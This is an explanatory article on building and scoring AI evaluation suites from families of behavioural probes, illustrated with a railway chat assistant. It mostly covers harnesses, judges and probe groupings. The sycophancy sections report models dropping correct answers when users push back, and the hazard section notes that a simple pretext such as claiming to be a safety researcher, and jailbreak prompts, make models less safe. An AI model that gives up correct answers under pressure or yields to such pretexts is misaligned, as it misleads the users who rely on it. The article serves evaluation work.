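# Building Reproducible AI Evaluation Suites from Families of Behavioural Probes

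## Behavioural probes, probe families and evaluation harnesses

A behavioural probe is a small test of an AI model. An evaluator puts the model in a defined situation, records what it writes or does, and scores the response by a fixed rule. AI developers, government institutes and outside evaluators use probes to find out how a language model behaves, ideally before people rely on it. Each probe tests only a narrow range of behaviour, so evaluators run many of them with software called an evaluation harness, which loads the probes, queries the model, scores the responses and stores the results.

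### From one question to a suite

A railway company wants a chat assistant on its website but worries that the language model behind it will make things up. A tester gives the model a timetable that has no information about bicycles, along with a message from a traveller asking whether bicycles are allowed on the 18:40 train. The model passes if it replies that the timetable doesn't cover this, and fails if it confidently answers yes or no, even if the guess is right. A single test case like this is called an *item*.

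The company can learn little from one item, since the model might behave oddly only on questions about bicycles. The tester therefore writes more items to the same design, about dogs, power sockets or wheelchair ramps, each with a document that lacks the answer. These items and their scoring rule make up a *probe*. It tests for one behaviour, which is inventing facts that the document does not contain.

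To test honesty more fully, the company would also like to know whether the assistant corrects a traveller who has the refund rules wrong, and whether it admits a mistake it made earlier in the conversation. Each of these needs its own probe, and the three probes form a *probe family*. If the company adds a family on handling personal data and another on giving in to angry customers, and runs and reports them all together, it has a *suite*.

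Honesty is the *construct*, the property the company cares about but cannot observe directly. The tester has only a record of passed and failed items. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, completed its *Best Practice* guidance in July 2026. The guidance advises evaluators to define the construct precisely before they run anything, because the definition limits what they may later claim. A company that defined the construct as "does not invent facts missing from the timetable" could not later claim that its assistant is honest.

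### The other kind of probe

Researchers who study the internals of language models use "probe" differently, to mean a *probing classifier*. This is a small model trained to read information from a larger model's activations, the numbers the larger model computes as it processes text.

In *Holmes*, Waldis, Perlitz and colleagues built a large benchmark to measure how well language models grasp grammar and meaning. They feed a sentence to a model with frozen weights and take the last layer's representation of a word, such as "cucumber". They then train a linear classifier to predict from this representation that the word is a noun. How well the classifier does on test examples estimates the model's grasp of parts of speech. The score doesn't depend on any text the model writes. Holmes repeats the procedure over 208 datasets, and its creators ran it on 59 models.

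They examine the model's internals because of a fair complaint about behavioural tests. If an evaluator asks a model to label the nouns in a sentence, the score mixes knowledge of grammar with skill at following instructions. Waldis and colleagues found that direct prompting about linguistic phenomena gave unreliable results. In their survey of 274 studies of models' linguistic competence, 74% used classifiers, so "probe" in that literature probably has this meaning.

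Behavioural probes still suit the railway company better, because travellers only see the assistant's output. A classifier might show that the model's activations differ between questions the timetable answers and questions it doesn't, but the assistant could still go on inventing bicycle rules. A probing classifier also needs access to the model's internals, whereas a behavioural probe works on any model that someone can send a message to.

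### What a model can do and what it tends to do

A *capability probe* measures what a model can do when it tries, while a *propensity probe* measures what it tends to do when it could act otherwise. The bicycle item belongs to a propensity probe because almost any current model can write that the timetable doesn't cover bicycles, and the company wants to know whether the model will do so.

*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) defines propensities as "systematic tendencies in model behaviour", including biases, stylistic preferences and personality-like traits. Its example is a system that is very good at assigning staff to tasks but has a gender or age bias. The system keeps producing unfair or poor allocations, although it can find the best one when those factors are absent. It would get full marks on a capability probe that left out gender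 and age.

More capability never hurts performance on a task, at least in the standard models of testing, whereas either too much or too little of a propensity can hurt it. One of Romero-Alvarado and colleagues' items offers a choice between $10 for certain, $30 with 50% probability and $500 with 1% probability. The average payoffs are $10, $15 and $5, so the middle option is best. A reckless model gets the item wrong by choosing the $500 option, and an overcautious one gets it wrong by taking the certain $10. A higher propensity score therefore can't be called better until someone has specified which level suits the situation.

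Propensities also add predictive power on some tasks. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues found that capabilities and propensities together predicted success on tasks better than either did alone. A follow-up, *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026), traces that effect to one tendency, ultracrepidarianism, which means giving an opinion without the necessary information. The effect appeared on benchmarks where half of the questions, like the bicycle item, have no answer in the supplied passage. The battery covers 28 propensities, from risk aversion to conformity, but the paper stresses that many of them will be irrelevant to any given task.

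Propensity items should be easy. If the model can't read the timetable, its failure isn't evidence about its honesty, so Romero-Alvarado and colleagues used low-difficulty questions. On a capability probe, evaluators may reword the prompt until the model refuses less and understands the task better, provided they tune on items that they keep out of the final score. This process is called elicitation. But rewording the prompt on a propensity probe can change the propensity being measured. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues shifted models up and down their propensity scales with prompts alone. A propensity score therefore describes a model under a particular prompt, and the railway company should test its assistant with the instructions it will have in use.

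### Benchmarks, harnesses and the path of one item

*Towards Evaluation Engineering* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a benchmark from a harness, two terms that people often use interchangeably. A benchmark consists of the tasks, data, reference answers and metrics. A harness is the software that calls the model, handles errors, and collects and reports the results. In the railway example, the bicycle items and their scoring rule are a small benchmark, which the company could run on any of several harnesses. Either part can be broken while the other is sound, and a bug in the harness can change a score even when every question stays the same.

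Zhao and colleagues studied 57 open-source harnesses. Two of the researchers independently read the documentation, checked unclear points in the source code or by running components, and sorted what users have to do into five stages, with nine steps in total. The sample contains only actively maintained GitHub projects with at least 500 stars, so it excludes harnesses that AI companies keep in-house. The stages are general enough that the bicycle item can be followed through all five.

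In *provisioning* (stage 0), the tester installs the harness and gives it credentials, in this case a key for the service that hosts the model. Testers can install all 57 harnesses from source code, but only 12 offer a ready-made container image, which is a packaged copy of the full software environment. A tester who wants to recreate the same environment later therefore usually has to build an image.

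*Specification* comes next and has three steps. The tester specifies the model and how to reach it, loads the inputs, and prepares whatever the scoring will need. The inputs here are the timetable and the traveller's message. A program can score a sum by matching the one right answer, but a reply can say in many different ways that the timetable doesn't cover bicycles. So the tester sets up a *judge*, a second language model that reads the reply and decides whether it asserts a bicycle rule. Of the 57 harnesses, 91.2% support prepared reference answers and 61.4% support judges. If a harness doesn't support judges, people often configure the judge outside it, which makes the whole evaluation harder to repeat.

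In the next stage, *execution*, the harness sends the prompt to the model and stores the reply. Each attempt is a *trial*, and the full record of a trial is its *transcript*. Because a model may reply differently to the same prompt, the tester may want several trials of each item. Of the harnesses, 94.7% can run a batch of prompts like this one, but only 31.6% support a loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. The company would need that loop if its assistant could look up bicycle rules in a booking system.

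*Assessment* turns transcripts into numbers. A *scorer*, in this case the judge, gives the bicycle reply a 1 or a 0, and the harness combines the scores from all trials and items into a score for the probe. Almost all harnesses (96.5%) can compute averages and similar statistics, but only 22.8% can report a measure of uncertainty. If one model scores 0.80 on the probe and another 0.76, the company can't tell from most harnesses whether the gap is more than chance.

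The last stage is *reporting*, which includes charts, dashboards, leaderboards and breakdowns by subgroup. It has the weakest support of the five stages. Dashboards, the most common feature, exist in 45.6% of the harnesses, and automatic warnings when a score drops from one run to the next exist in 8.8%. A *run* is one execution of a probe or suite on one model under fixed settings. A company that plans to rerun its suite after every model update would probably miss these warnings most.

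Some harnesses can't run a suite like the railway's. Zhao and colleagues sort their sample into four types and find consistent support for judges in only one, the "full-stack" platforms, which make up 17.5% of the total. The largest type, at 40.4%, runs models over fixed, published collections of tasks. This works well for capability questions with known answers, but less well for open-ended questions about honesty.

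### From CheckList to Inspect

Behavioural testing comes from software engineering, where testers have long checked a program's outputs without reading its code. Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues applied the idea to language software in 2020 with CheckList, whose test types still serve as patterns for writing items. In 2022 several hundred researchers pooled more than 200 tasks in BIG-bench, and Stanford released HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), which aimed to test many models under the same conditions. According to systems-analysis.ru's *HELM Benchmark*, its first round covered 30 models and 42 scenarios and measured calibration, bias and toxicity as well as accuracy. EleutherAI, an open research group, had meanwhile built its LM Evaluation Harness, a common interface to other people's benchmarks. The UK AI Security Institute open-sourced its own harness, Inspect, in May 2024.

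Two of these are in active development. Sutawika, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2026) published version 0.4.12 of *EleutherAI/lm-evaluation-harness* in May 2026, and EleutherAI's project page, *Language Model Evaluation Harness*, previews a larger redesign. Inspect now has a companion collection of more than 200 ready-made evaluations, according to the AI Security Institute's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*, and the evaluation group METR runs its own platform on top of Inspect. Apollo Research's *Apollo is adopting Inspect* explains why Apollo gave up its in-house framework after a three-month trial. Moving tests into partners' software had been difficult, and Apollo expected Inspect to gain features that would have taken its own staff months to build. Apollo also expected to lose some control over design and to spend weeks on migration.

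Under HELM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*, volunteers have maintained the code since June 1, 2026, and the leaderboards take no new evaluations. According to the policy, parts of HELM may stop working because many scenarios depend on outside services that change and on models that providers withdraw. BIG-bench is now used mainly through other tools. For example, EleutherAI lists BIG-Bench-Hard, a difficult subset, among its tasks.

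Anyone who moves between these tools and the guidance will find different words for roughly the same things.

| Term | The Network | Zhao and colleagues | EleutherAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| item | test item | test instance | document |
| probe | evaluation | benchmark | task |
| probe family | — | — | group |
| harness | evaluation framework | evaluation harness | evaluation harness |
| judge | LLM-as-a-judge | judge | LLM judge |

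### What the international guidance leaves out

The Network's document is the closest thing to an official manual for this work. The Network brings together nine countries, including the United States, Japan and Kenya, plus the European Union. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) calls the document the group's first best-practice guidance. The guidance is for third-party evaluators who run automated tests, mostly capability evaluations that someone else has built.

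Its stated scope is narrow. The Network excludes propensity evaluations, the interpretation of results, and advice on how evaluators should build their own evaluations. It also excludes tests of AI agents and of safeguards, although it considers many of its practices applicable to agents. The railway company would find sound advice on how to keep logs, label versions and check a judge against human graders, all of which also applies to propensity probes. It would find very little on how to write the bicycle items or what a poor score on them would mean. According to the AI Security Institute, the Network's further work will give particular attention to agentic capabilities, so propensity is not the announced next step.

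## How a single probe is built and scored

The railway company's suite has a family of probes on giving in to angry customers. One of them tests whether the assistant drops a correct answer when a traveller insists on a wrong one. The tester who builds it must make eight choices, any of which can change the final score: the claim, the scenario template, the variations, the control condition, the response format, the scorer, the direction of the score, and the rule for refusals and unreadable answers.

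### The claim and the template

A claim is useful only if the results could prove it false. "The assistant isn't sycophantic" is too vague to disprove (sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear). The tester instead writes, "If the assistant has correctly answered a question from the timetable, it keeps that answer when the traveller disputes it and insists on a wrong one."

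The word "disputes" matters because different kinds of pressure give different results. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) reports tests of models that handle images as well as text. In a single message, pressure labelled "statement" produced sycophantic answers 58% of the time on average, against 45% for "authority" and 40% for "social" pressure. Over several messages, social pressure became stronger than authority. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) reports that a test in which the user states an opinion and a test in which the user disputes the model's answer produce nearly unrelated rankings of the same models. The company's angry travellers mostly dispute answers, so the simulated user in its probe disputes the model's answer.

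The scenario template is the fixed text of the probe, with slots for the parts that change. Here the model gets a timetable and a question such as "When does the last train to {destination} leave?" After it answers, the traveller replies, "That's wrong. It leaves at {wrong time}. I take it every week." Combining ten destinations with ten kinds of question (last departure, platform, fare and so on) gives 100 items.

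A mistake in a template carries over to every item generated from it. If the timetable lists different trains for weekdays and Sundays and the question doesn't mention the day, a model can give a reasonable answer and still be marked wrong. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* suggests that two experts should independently reach the same verdict on any item. It also recommends writing a reference solution, a known good answer that passes every scorer, to prove that the item is solvable. If a strong model fails an item on every one of many trials, the item is probably broken.

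### Variations

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020), which introduced CheckList, sorts behavioural tests into three types. It applies them to commercial sentiment classifiers, which label a text as positive, negative or neutral. Those systems are long out of date, but the test types work just as well on a chat assistant.

A *minimum functionality test* is a set of simple cases with known answers. For example, every sentence from the template "I {negation} {positive verb} the {thing}", such as "I didn't love the food", is negative. Google's classifier got 76.4% of these wrong. For the railway, the equivalent is a simple question that the timetable answers directly.

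In an *invariance test*, the tester changes something that shouldn't matter and checks that the output stays the same. When Ribeiro and colleagues replaced place names in tweets to airlines, such as Cuba with Canada, Google's classifier changed its prediction in 20.8% of cases. The railway's tester could add a typo to the traveller's question or change the traveller's name.

A *directional expectation test* changes the input in a way that should move the output in a known direction. Adding "You are lame." to a tweet should not make its sentiment more positive, yet Google's score rose by more than the allowed margin in 34.6% of such tests. On the bicycle probe, the tester could add a line to the timetable saying that trains carry bicycles. The reply should then change from "the timetable doesn't cover this" to "yes".

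Invariance and directional tests do not need a correct answer for each item, because the scorer only compares two outputs. This helps with open-ended replies, which have no list of right answers. The method also seems to help people find faults. In a user study by Ribeiro and colleagues, practitioners with CheckList wrote twice as many tests as those without it and found almost three times as many bugs.

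The two bicycle items, with and without the extra line, form a *minimal pair*. They differ in one detail, so a difference between the replies probably comes from that detail. The pair also helps detect a model that would get full marks on the original probe by telling every traveller "the timetable doesn't cover this", even though such a model would be useless.

Reversed framings apply the same idea to opinions. If a model agrees that remote work is more productive than office work, it may favour remote work, or it may agree with whatever it reads. The tester can tell which by also presenting the opposite claim. *BiasLab* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool built around such pairs of claims. The study tested ten models on six workplace topics in twelve languages, with 30 repetitions of each framing, for 43,200 responses in total. Each repetition wrapped the claim in a randomly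 chosen introduction and closing instruction, since wording alone can shift answers.

LLaMA 4 Maverick agreed on average that a five-day week benefits organisations more than a four-day week, but it agreed more strongly that a four-day week benefits them more. An evaluator who tested only the first claim would have recorded a preference for five days.

### The control condition and the hold rate

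The pressure probe needs a control with the same 100 questions but without the angry reply. Suppose the model gets 80 right in the control and 72 right under pressure, and all 72 are among those 80.

Its raw score is 72 out of 100, or 72%, which is how often a traveller who argues ends up with the right answer. This score combines two kinds of error, since the model got 20 questions wrong without pressure and dropped a correct answer under pressure on only 8. The *hold rate* counts only the questions the model got right without pressure, so it fits the tester's claim much better. Here it is 72 out of 80, or 90%. Some researchers report the opposite rate. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) uses an "abandon rate", the share of known items on which the model moves away from the correct answer, which here is 8 out of 80, or 10%.

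The two scores can rank models differently. A model with 95 right in the control and 76 of those right under pressure has a higher raw score (76%) but a lower hold rate (80%) than the first. The company should prefer this second model if travellers only need correct times, and the first if it wants an assistant that keeps its correct answers under pressure. Comparing hold rates fairly also requires checking the items both models got right in the control, since a model that gets only the easy items right may be less likely to change its answers.

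Many studies report a *flip rate*, the share of answers that change after pushback. As *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* points out, this measure treats correcting a wrong answer the same as abandoning a right one. In the railway example, no answers changed from wrong to right. If 5 of the 20 wrong answers had become right, the raw score would have risen to 77%, but the hold rate would still have been 90%. The tester should therefore publish all four counts: right both times, wrong both times, right then wrong, and wrong then right.

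Guessing can also look like caving in, because a model that guesses on a multiple-choice question will sometimes be right in the control and then guess differently the next time. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) deals with this by keeping only questions that the model answers correctly both before and after the options are swapped. This makes it more likely that the hold rate is based on answers the model knows.

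A model may also change its answer just because someone asked again. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), a neutral "Are you sure?" changed 4–11% of answers, while false claims from the user changed 15–34%. This is a good reason to add a second control with a neutral follow-up. If the railway's model loses 4 of its 80 correct answers to "Are you sure?", the traveller's insistence accounts for only about half of the 8 answers the model lost under pressure.

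The tester can't borrow this correction from another model. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* reports that pushback with no content flipped 0.8% of known answers from Gemma-2-9B and 38.6% from Llama-3.1-8B. For Llama, a stated wrong opinion flipped slightly fewer, 32.8%.

### The response format and the scorer

The response format determines which scorers can work. If the model must put the departure time alone on the last line, a few lines of code can score the reply. Free text is closer to what travellers see, but a person or a model has to read it to score it.

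| Scorer | Example from the railway | Good for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | The last line must be "22:14" | Short answers with one correct form | Fails "10.14 pm" |
| Program check | A script confirms that the booking system issued no refund | Results that leave a trace in software | Misses good solutions nobody foresaw |
| Human raters | Two staff members read each reply | Subtle cases, and checking other scorers | Slow, expensive, and people disagree |
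| Judge | A second model applies a written rubric | Large numbers of free-text replies | Makes errors and can change its verdict |

Anthropic describes a program check that wrongly failed Claude Opus 4.5 on a flight-booking item. The model had found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result than the expected solution. Someone would have had to read the transcript to know why the model failed.

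For the pressure probe, the tester asks for the time on the last line, converts times to one format with a script, and scores them by exact match. The bicycle probe still needs its judge because its replies are free text. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that automated scoring pulls evaluators towards testing whatever machines can score easily.

### How a judge's errors change a pass rate

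To validate the judge, the company's staff label a sample of replies and compare their labels with the judge's. The overall agreement rate can be misleading. If 95% of replies are fine, a judge that passes everything agrees with the staff 95% of the time but never catches an invented rule. The tester therefore needs both the *false-pass rate*, which is the share of bad replies that the judge passes, and the *false-fail rate*, which is the share of good replies that it fails.

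Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how these two rates distort a score:

observed pass rate = true pass rate × (1 − false-fail rate) + (1 − true pass rate) × false-pass rate

If a judge has a false-pass rate of 0.3 and a false-fail rate of 0.1, a model with a true pass rate of 50% on the bicycle probe scores 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3, or 60%. A model with a true pass rate of 90% scores 84%. The judge overstates pass rates below 75% and understates those above it, and a real gap of 40 points between two models shrinks to 24.

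Rearranging the formula removes the bias:

true pass rate = (observed pass rate − false-pass rate) ÷ (1 − false-pass rate − false-fail rate)

For the first model, (0.60 − 0.30) ÷ 0.60 gives back 50%. The correction works even if the share of good replies differs between the labelled sample and the test, as long as the judge's error rates are the same in both.

But the corrected score is less certain because the company has only estimated the error rates. If its staff label 100 good replies and 100 bad ones, Lee and colleagues' variance formula gives the corrected 50% a 95% margin of error of about 9 points either way, even with an unlimited number of judged replies. With only 100 judged replies, the margin is about 18 points.

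A weak judge helps little on a single run. If the staff skipped the judge, labelled 200 randomly chosen replies and reported that pass rate, the margin would be about 7 points. Lee and colleagues found the same on real data from Chatbot Arena, a collection of people's votes between pairs of chatbot answers, where none of the seven judges they tested beat using the human labels directly. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini did beat them. A weak judge is more useful if the company can label replies once and reuse the error rates each time it tests a new model.

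Using the same correction for a judge's errors across models is risky, because it can mislead badly when the judge's error rates differ between them. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measures judge quality as 1 minus the sum of the two error rates, so 1 is perfect and 0 is worthless. Gemma 4 31B scored 0.64 and 0.67 when judging two models' answers to maths questions, but 0.18 and 0.53 when judging the same two models on biology. In the biology case, the shared correction identified the wrong model as the better one with high confidence.

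For example, suppose two assistants both have a true pass rate of 50% on the bicycle probe, and the judge fails 10% of good replies from each. It passes 30% of bad replies from the first assistant but only 10% from the second, perhaps because the first one's made-up claims sound more official. The judge therefore passes 60% of the first assistant's replies and 50% of the second's. If the tester corrects both results with the first assistant's error rates, they become 50% and 33%, which widens the gap from 10 points to about 17 even though the true rates are equal. The railway company should therefore label a fresh sample of replies whenever the model behind its assistant changes.

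A second judge is a cheaper but weaker check. Guey and colleagues had another model re-score 600 of their responses, and the two judges chose the same category 96.3% of the time. This agreement makes careless errors less likely, but it can't rule out errors that both judges share.

### Whether a judge repeats its verdicts

Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, had GPT-4.1 compare two models' fixed answers to 500 prompts several times. Yorke pinned the judge's version and set its temperature to zero, a setting meant to remove randomness from its output. Between runs, the overall score moved by about one point, but the outcome changed on 21.2% of prompts. Most of these changes cancelled out. Between the first two runs, for example, 56 outcomes moved towards one model and 49 towards the other. Changes were most common where the judge had found little difference between the answers.

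Other tests found steadier verdicts, but individual verdicts still varied more than the overall results. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) reports a pilot with 50 prompts and ten reruns of the judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The judge gave the same verdict every time on 80% of the prompts, and the overall winner never changed. In *ListQA* (2026), a judge re-scored three models' answers to factual questions five times. The average scores varied by at most 0.0017 between runs on a scale from 0 to 1, but 10–14% of the answers got different scores across runs.

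An average over many items can therefore be repeatable even when individual verdicts aren't. This matters for the hold rate, which compares each item's verdict in the control with its verdict under pressure. Exact match scores the same answer the same way every time, but if a judge scored the pressure probe and changed 6% of its verdicts at random, a model that kept all its answers could appear to abandon about five of its 80 correct ones.

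Repeatable verdicts aren't necessarily accurate, either. When Yorke told the judge to give only a verdict, without reasoning first, outcomes changed on 5.6% of prompts between reruns. But this steadier judge called ties on 43.5% of prompts, against 18.5% under the default instructions, and the overall score fell by 4 points. The experiment doesn't show which version was right. Judges that have to name a winner have the opposite problem. According to *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), they often pick one even when their own separate scores for the two answers differ little.

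Many benchmarks come with a particular commercial judge built in, which is a practical difficulty because its provider may change or withdraw it. *JudgeArena* (Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues, 2026) puts four such benchmarks into one open-source tool that lets the user choose the judge. The researchers also compared several judges with human preferences using Cohen's kappa, on which 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The best judges reached only 0.17, but the researchers themselves reached only 0.2 when they annotated 200 examples. People's preferences between two good answers are hard to predict, so the low figures are little guide to how well a judge would spot an invented bicycle rule.

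The open model Gemma 4 31B matched the best commercial judge in the comparison at about half the cost ($0.25 per 1,000 verdicts against $0.47). Open judges also have the advantage that a company can keep its own copy. Lushtaku and colleagues couldn't distinguish the judges' agreement with people from chance in three languages, which JudgeArena leaves out by default. A railway with international travellers would have to validate its judge in each language it serves.

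JudgeArena also stores the settings of every run, including a digital fingerprint of the judge's prompt that reveals any later change to it. Lushtaku and colleagues describe their runs as fully reproducible but acknowledge that hosted models change over time and calculations on graphics chips can vary slightly, so someone with the stored settings can repeat the procedure exactly and still get different verdicts.

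A few fixed test cases can show whether a hosted judge has changed. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) describes an essay-scoring study in which every judge scored the same 12 essays at the beginning, middle and end of data collection. Partway through, one provider stopped serving its model, and all 12 checks failed. The railway's tester could keep a dozen bicycle replies with agreed labels and send them to the judge before each run.

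### Score direction, refusals and unreadable answers

The tester has to record whether a high score is good or bad, because a hold rate of 90% is good but an abandon rate of 90% is terrible. Reversed framings make this harder. Guey and colleagues score agreement from +2 (strongly agree) to −2 (strongly disagree), then flip the sign for the reversed claim so that a positive score means the same thing for both claims. On leadership, GPT-5.2 scored −2.00 for the claim that male managers are more effective and, after the flip, +0.98 for the claim that female managers are. The average, −0.51, counts as a preference for female managers.

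The second figure means that GPT-5.2 also disagreed with the claim about women, because Guey and colleagues had already flipped the score's sign. The flipped score looks like agreement, and they describe it as partial endorsement of the claim. The model rejected both statements, but more strongly rejected the one favouring men. That asymmetry is real, but a company choosing a hiring tool would interpret it very differently from a belief that women manage better. Publishing the unflipped scores next to the flipped ones would prevent this kind of mistake.

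The tester should decide how to score refusals before the first run. Suppose that in 3 of the 8 cases where the railway's model didn't keep its correct answer, it wrote "Please ask the station staff" instead of accepting the traveller's time. If the tester counts these as abandoned answers, the hold rate is 72 out of 80, or 90%. If the tester leaves them out, it is 72 out of 77, or 93.5%. The first rule suits the claim that the assistant keeps its answer. With either rule, the tester should report the number of refusals beside the score.

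BiasLab's results show that the way refusals and evasive replies are scored can change how models rank. Its judge labels these replies "neutral", which counts as 0, and the tool reports how often that happens. On remote work, GLM-4.7 Flash scored +0.34 with 55% of its replies neutral, while Claude Sonnet 4 scored +0.58 with 6% neutral, so Claude seems to favour remote work more. Excluding the neutral replies reverses the order, with averages of about 0.76 for GLM and 0.62 for Claude.

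Answers that the scoring software can't read should never receive a score that a real answer could also get. Guey and colleagues discovered that their software had mistakenly recorded 4.92% of responses as neutral. These were disagreements in Russian, Arabic, Bengali or French that had no entry in the scoring table. The researchers corrected the figures, but a separate "could not read" category would have exposed the fault immediately, because one unreadable reply in twenty is more than anyone would expect.

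### Separate items for tuning and reporting

Testers usually make mistakes on the first attempt. The script misreads certain times, the rubric confuses the judge, or a question turns out to have two answers. It is risky to fix these problems using the same items that produce the final score. If a tester tries twenty versions of a rubric on 50 replies and keeps the one that agrees best with the staff, that agreement will be partly luck and will probably be lower on new replies.

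The Network suggests dividing the items into three non-overlapping sets. An *exploratory set* of 2–5 items is for trying things by hand and reading the replies. A *tuning set*, typically 70–80% of the items, is for adjusting prompts and settings. The remaining 20–30% form the *evaluation set*, which evaluators don't look at during tuning and use only for the reported result. The Network calls these percentages a rule of thumb and notes that the absolute number of items usually matters more.

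Applying the percentages to a small probe would leave too few items for a precise final score. Of the railway's 100 items, perhaps 25 would be left for that score, and the model would answer about 20 of them correctly. If it then abandoned one of those answers, the hold rate would move by five points. Since the template makes new items easy to write, the tester can add six more destinations, which gives 60 extra items for exploration and tuning, and keep the original 100 for the report. Dividing the items by destination also means that no reported item is a near copy of one the tester has already worked on.

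The Network wrote its advice for capability tests. On a propensity probe, new wording can shift the behaviour being measured, so the tester tunes only for clarity, checking that the questions have one answer, that the script reads the last line correctly, and that the judge on the bicycle probe applies its rubric as intended. Once the rubric is final, the staff label a new batch of replies, because the judge's error rates on the batch used to refine the rubric would be misleadingly low.

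## How probes are grouped into families

A suite soon holds too many probes to read about one by one, so evaluators group them into families and report a score for each family. The railway company could group its pressure probe with other tests of sycophancy, other tests of mistakes that make people miss trains, or other tests that run as a conversation. The grouping determines which failures readers see side by side and whether anyone notices that a test is missing, though it doesn't change the model's replies.

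### By behaviour

The railway company has so far grouped its probes by behaviour, and researchers often do the same. *No Matter Who You Are* (2026) measures sycophancy with several existing benchmarks. One of them, SycophancyEval, tests whether a model drops a correct answer when the user doubts it. Another, ELEPHANT, tests social sycophancy, such as accepting the user's flattering account of a moral dispute. With both in one family, a reader can check whether a change that makes a model firmer about facts also makes it flatter users less.

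Two tests in families with the same name may have little in common. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) includes an honesty task in which a model answers a question in one word and rates its confidence from 0 to 10, then rates it again after seeing its own answer. The task measures whether the model's confidence matches its accuracy and stays consistent. The railway's honesty family tests for invented rules, so a model could do well on one and badly on the other. The same study tests sycophancy with 52 moral dilemmas, in which the user suggests the opposite of the model's original verdict. Because a dilemma may have no right answer, this task can't show whether a model keeps to the facts when a user contradicts them. Anyone who publishes a family score should therefore list the probes used to calculate it.

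Grouping probes by behaviour also hides how serious each failure is. An assistant that gives in to a traveller who is wrong about the colour of a train loses as many points as one that gives in about the time of the last train home, even though the second mistake could leave the traveller stranded.

### By hazard

AILuminate, a safety benchmark for chatbots from the nonprofit MLCommons, puts the possible consequences first. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate*, describe its 12 hazard categories, which fall into three groups:

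- **Physical:** violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and indiscriminate weapons.
- **Nonphysical:** intellectual property, defamation, nonviolent crimes, hate, and privacy.
- **Contextual:** sexual content, and specialised advice on elections, finance, health or law.

Contextual hazards are harmful only in some settings, so a company can leave those categories out if they don't apply to its product. The official test and a separate practice set each have 1,000 prompts per category.

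The word "hazard" is deliberate. *The Responsible Foundation Model Development Cheatsheet* (2024) separates hazards, which are interactions with a model that create a risk, from harms, which are the bad effects that follow. AILuminate classifies the content of replies and doesn't estimate how many people those replies would hurt.

This grouping suits buyers such as the railway company, which could go straight to the privacy category because its assistant handles bookings. But the category describes the prompt, and a reply can break the rules of a different category or of several. Ghosh and colleagues ask their human annotators only whether a reply is unacceptable under any category, so a slur in reply to a privacy prompt could count against the model under privacy even though the reply revealed no private data.

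*Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024) describes an attempt to make the benchmark's categories mutually exclusive. In version 1.0, however, hate-motivated crimes appear under both violent and nonviolent crimes, and hate also has its own category.

A hazard score also depends on how hard the user tries to get harmful material. AILuminate's prompts imitate users who ask for it outright and users who add a simple pretext, such as claiming to be a safety researcher, but not expert attackers. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, several leading models earned "Good" or "Very Good" ratings on AILuminate under standard use, but every model tested became less safe when given prompts designed to break its defences. MLCommons now has a draft benchmark for these attacks, known as jailbreaks. It keeps the same hazard categories and measures how far a model's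 safety drops under attack, which a single score per hazard can't show.

### By scenario and metric

HELM combines two lists, one of things a model might have to do and one of qualities it should have. As Liang, Bommasani and colleagues explain in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a scenario consists of a task, a domain and a language, such as answering questions about doctors' clinical notes in English. They chose 16 core scenarios and seven kinds of metric: accuracy, calibration, robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. (Calibration is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy.)

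Most earlier benchmarks measured accuracy on one dataset and toxicity, if at all, on another. HELM applies as many of the seven metrics as possible to each scenario, which makes conflicts between metrics visible. In the 2022 study, the model TNLG v2 had the third-highest accuracy on questions about books and film scripts, at 72.6%, but its score fell to 38.9% when the testers made small changes to the text that shouldn't have mattered.

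Sixteen scenarios and seven metrics make 112 combinations, of which Liang and colleagues measured 98. Eight of the 14 missing combinations are bias and toxicity on four multiple-choice scenarios, where the model writes no text that could be biased or toxic. The other six are calibration, robustness and fairness on two summarisation scenarios. Liang and colleagues doubted that the robustness and fairness measurements would be valid, since it's hard to specify how a good summary should change when the article's wording changes.

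Nine of the grid's 16 core scenarios are question answering, so a plain average over scenarios mostly reflects that one task. Liang and colleagues tried to cover tasks, domains and languages separately, not in every combination, and they acknowledge that this could miss important interactions, such as how well a model detects toxicity in text written by marginalised groups.

### By software class

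Programmers also group probes by how the code is organised. GenderBench, an open-source suite for gender bias, has 14 probes. Each probe is a class, a self-contained unit of code that holds its own prompts and scoring method. According to the documentation, an evaluator passes a list of these probes to a Harness object, which runs them one after another. The Harness also applies shared settings, such as whether to calculate confidence intervals, and stores the results under each probe's class name. GenderBench's "harness" is thus closer to a suite than to a whole evaluation harness.

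The security-testing tool garak groups related probes into modules. Its probes produce prompts, and separate detectors score the replies. A harness matches detectors to probes, so one detector can serve many probes.

This makes it easy to see exactly what ran and to add or remove a probe, but the results are harder to interpret. For example, the HiringAn and HiringBloomberg probes in GenderBench are named after the experiments they copy. A reader needs the overview in *GenderBench* (Pikuliak, 2025) to learn that both measure unfair differences in outcomes, while BusinessVocabulary measures stereotypes in letters and staff reviews.

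### Tracing a score through five levels

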